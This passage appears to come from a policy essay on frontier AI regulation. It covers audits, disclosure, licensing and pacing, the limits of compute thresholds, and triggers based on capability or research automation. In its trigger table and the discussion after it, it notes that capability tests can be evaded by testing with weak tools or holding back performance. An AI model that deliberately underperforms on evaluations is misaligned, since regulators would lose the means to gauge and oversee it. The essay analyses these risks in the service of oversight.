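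The best reply is that much of the work overlaps. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* is sceptical of numerical estimates of extinction, but argues that one can reject the prediction and still support the precaution. Someone worried about superintelligence and someone worried about a faulty hospital system both need to know who can inspect the AI, who can switch it off and who is responsible when it fails. But the overlap is far from complete. Limits on training runs don't help a person whose voice a fraudster has copied, and legislators have limited time to address both.

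### Measures worth having either way

The table sorts the main proposals by how much their value depends on AGI being near.

| Measure | Value if AGI is out of reach | Further value if AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Other firms can repair the same weakness | Early signs that control is failing |
| Independent audits | A check on today's safeguards | A check that safeguards keep up |
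| Whistleblower protection | Exposes ordinary misconduct | Reveals progress that a company has hidden |
| Disclosure of internal progress | Warning of new hacking tools before release | Warning that AI is taking over research |
| Licensing before release | Can block models that are already dangerous | Can block far more dangerous ones |
| Pacing (slower development) | Little, and it delays useful products | Time for safety research |
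| Limits on RSI | Little, and they slow useful research | Keep people in control of successor models |

The measures in the first four rows are fairly cheap, and states have begun to adopt some of them. In *United States*, a legal briefing from November 2026, Tam notes that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and that Connecticut protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks. But an audit is useful only if the auditor can see the relevant systems, and a company can satisfy a badly written law with paperwork alone.

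Disclosure is also valuable because it could show officials whether strong oversight is needed, and the decision model can estimate that value. Suppose an official thinks the claim has an 8% chance of being right. Strong oversight would save 0.8 units on average and cost 1, so the official rejects it. If disclosure revealed the truth in time, the official could impose strong oversight only when the claim was right, which makes the information worth 0.08 × (10 − 1) = 0.72 units on average. For an official who thinks the chance is 50% and would choose strong oversight anyway, the information is worth 0.5 units, because it has a 50% chance of avoiding the 1-unit cost of unnecessary rules.

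Real disclosures would be less conclusive, as the competing interpretations of Anthropic's acceleration show, and they might come too late. But information is most valuable to people near the break-even point, so officials who are undecided about AGI have the strongest reason to demand it.

Licensing falls between the two groups. Even if AGI is impossible, a power to block a model's release may be justified if the model can break into well-protected systems. But requiring a licence for every new model imposes costs before anyone has found a danger, and it may protect established companies from competition. The more harm officials expect from stronger models, the easier these drawbacks are to justify.

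Pacing also raises a legal problem, because competitors who agree to slow down are agreeing to restrict supply, which competition law normally forbids. Thomas therefore proposes an antitrust exception for coordination on safety. Officials would have to supervise this coordination closely, since companies could also use it to keep prices high.

### Why compute thresholds lose their grip

Most rules for frontier AI need a trigger that determines which developers or models they cover. Training compute is attractive because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. But it is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are what officials care about, and several developments are weakening the link between the two.

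Better training algorithms can make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. By the estimate quoted earlier, developers need about 2.5 times less compute each year to reach the same performance. At that rate, a developer could reproduce a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the amount that triggers the American rules, with a tenth of that compute in about 2.5 years (ln 10 / ln 2.5). Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would then cover more and more small developers.

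Other improvements come after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, call these "non-model gains". (The Altman here is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind.) They divide today's gains into three kinds:

- Inference gain comes from letting a model reason for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
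- Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Once people know how to build a system like this, the method spreads freely.
- Asset gain comes from special data or equipment that the developer never had. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

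A threshold that counts only training compute misses all of these gains. A test before release may miss them too, because a developer can't try every tool its customers will later build. Continual learning would make this worse, because a model whose weights changed as it worked could lose its safety training after passing the test. Hassabis considers continual learning one of the abilities missing for AGI, but it would also make his proposed 30-day review less reliable.

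Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the main objection: the most impressive systems still rely on models at or near the frontier, so training compute remains useful for finding the developers that need attention first. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things with them. They want governments to supplement rules for models with rules for companies, for the systems built on top of models, for agents and for cloud providers. Each kind of rule has its own problems. Cloud providers, for example, would have to watch for misuse without reading their customers' private data. Google would benefit if some responsibility moved from developers to the firms that build on their models, though its cloud business would take on new duties.

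### Triggers based on capability or research automation

| Trigger | When officials can know | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better algorithms, long reasoning, tools | Train just below the limit |
| Measured capability | During or after training | Abilities the tests don't bring out | Test with weak tools, or hold back performance |
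| Automation of AI research | While research is under way | Dangerous models built mainly by people | Choose a favourable way of counting |

Capability is the trigger closest to what matters, and Hassabis's benchmark scores are an example, but capability is hard to measure. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games would fall on opposite sides of an 80% limit. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, so Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three months and eventually using ones that developers have never seen. He thinks developers will value the prestige of being called a frontier lab. That gives them a reason to score well, but they also have a reason to score badly once a high score brings expensive duties.

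A trigger based on research automation would apply before a company has a product to release, which matters most if the self-improvement claim is right. Amodei's tests and the disclosures in Representative Trahan's revised bill would both cover such research, but the figures come from the companies. Anthropic's 26% figure relies on ratings by its own models, and its private data implied a speed-up of 1.97 when its threshold was 2. A legal trigger would need a measure that outsiders could check, such as the share of a company's computing power that its research agents use.

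Thomas would start with a limit of 10^26 operations because it is usable now, and replace it with a capability test when the science is good enough. Established companies would gain from drawing the line in their own favour, so he would have the supervising agency draw it. He would also let the agency designate any firm that had plainly arranged its business to stay below the limit.
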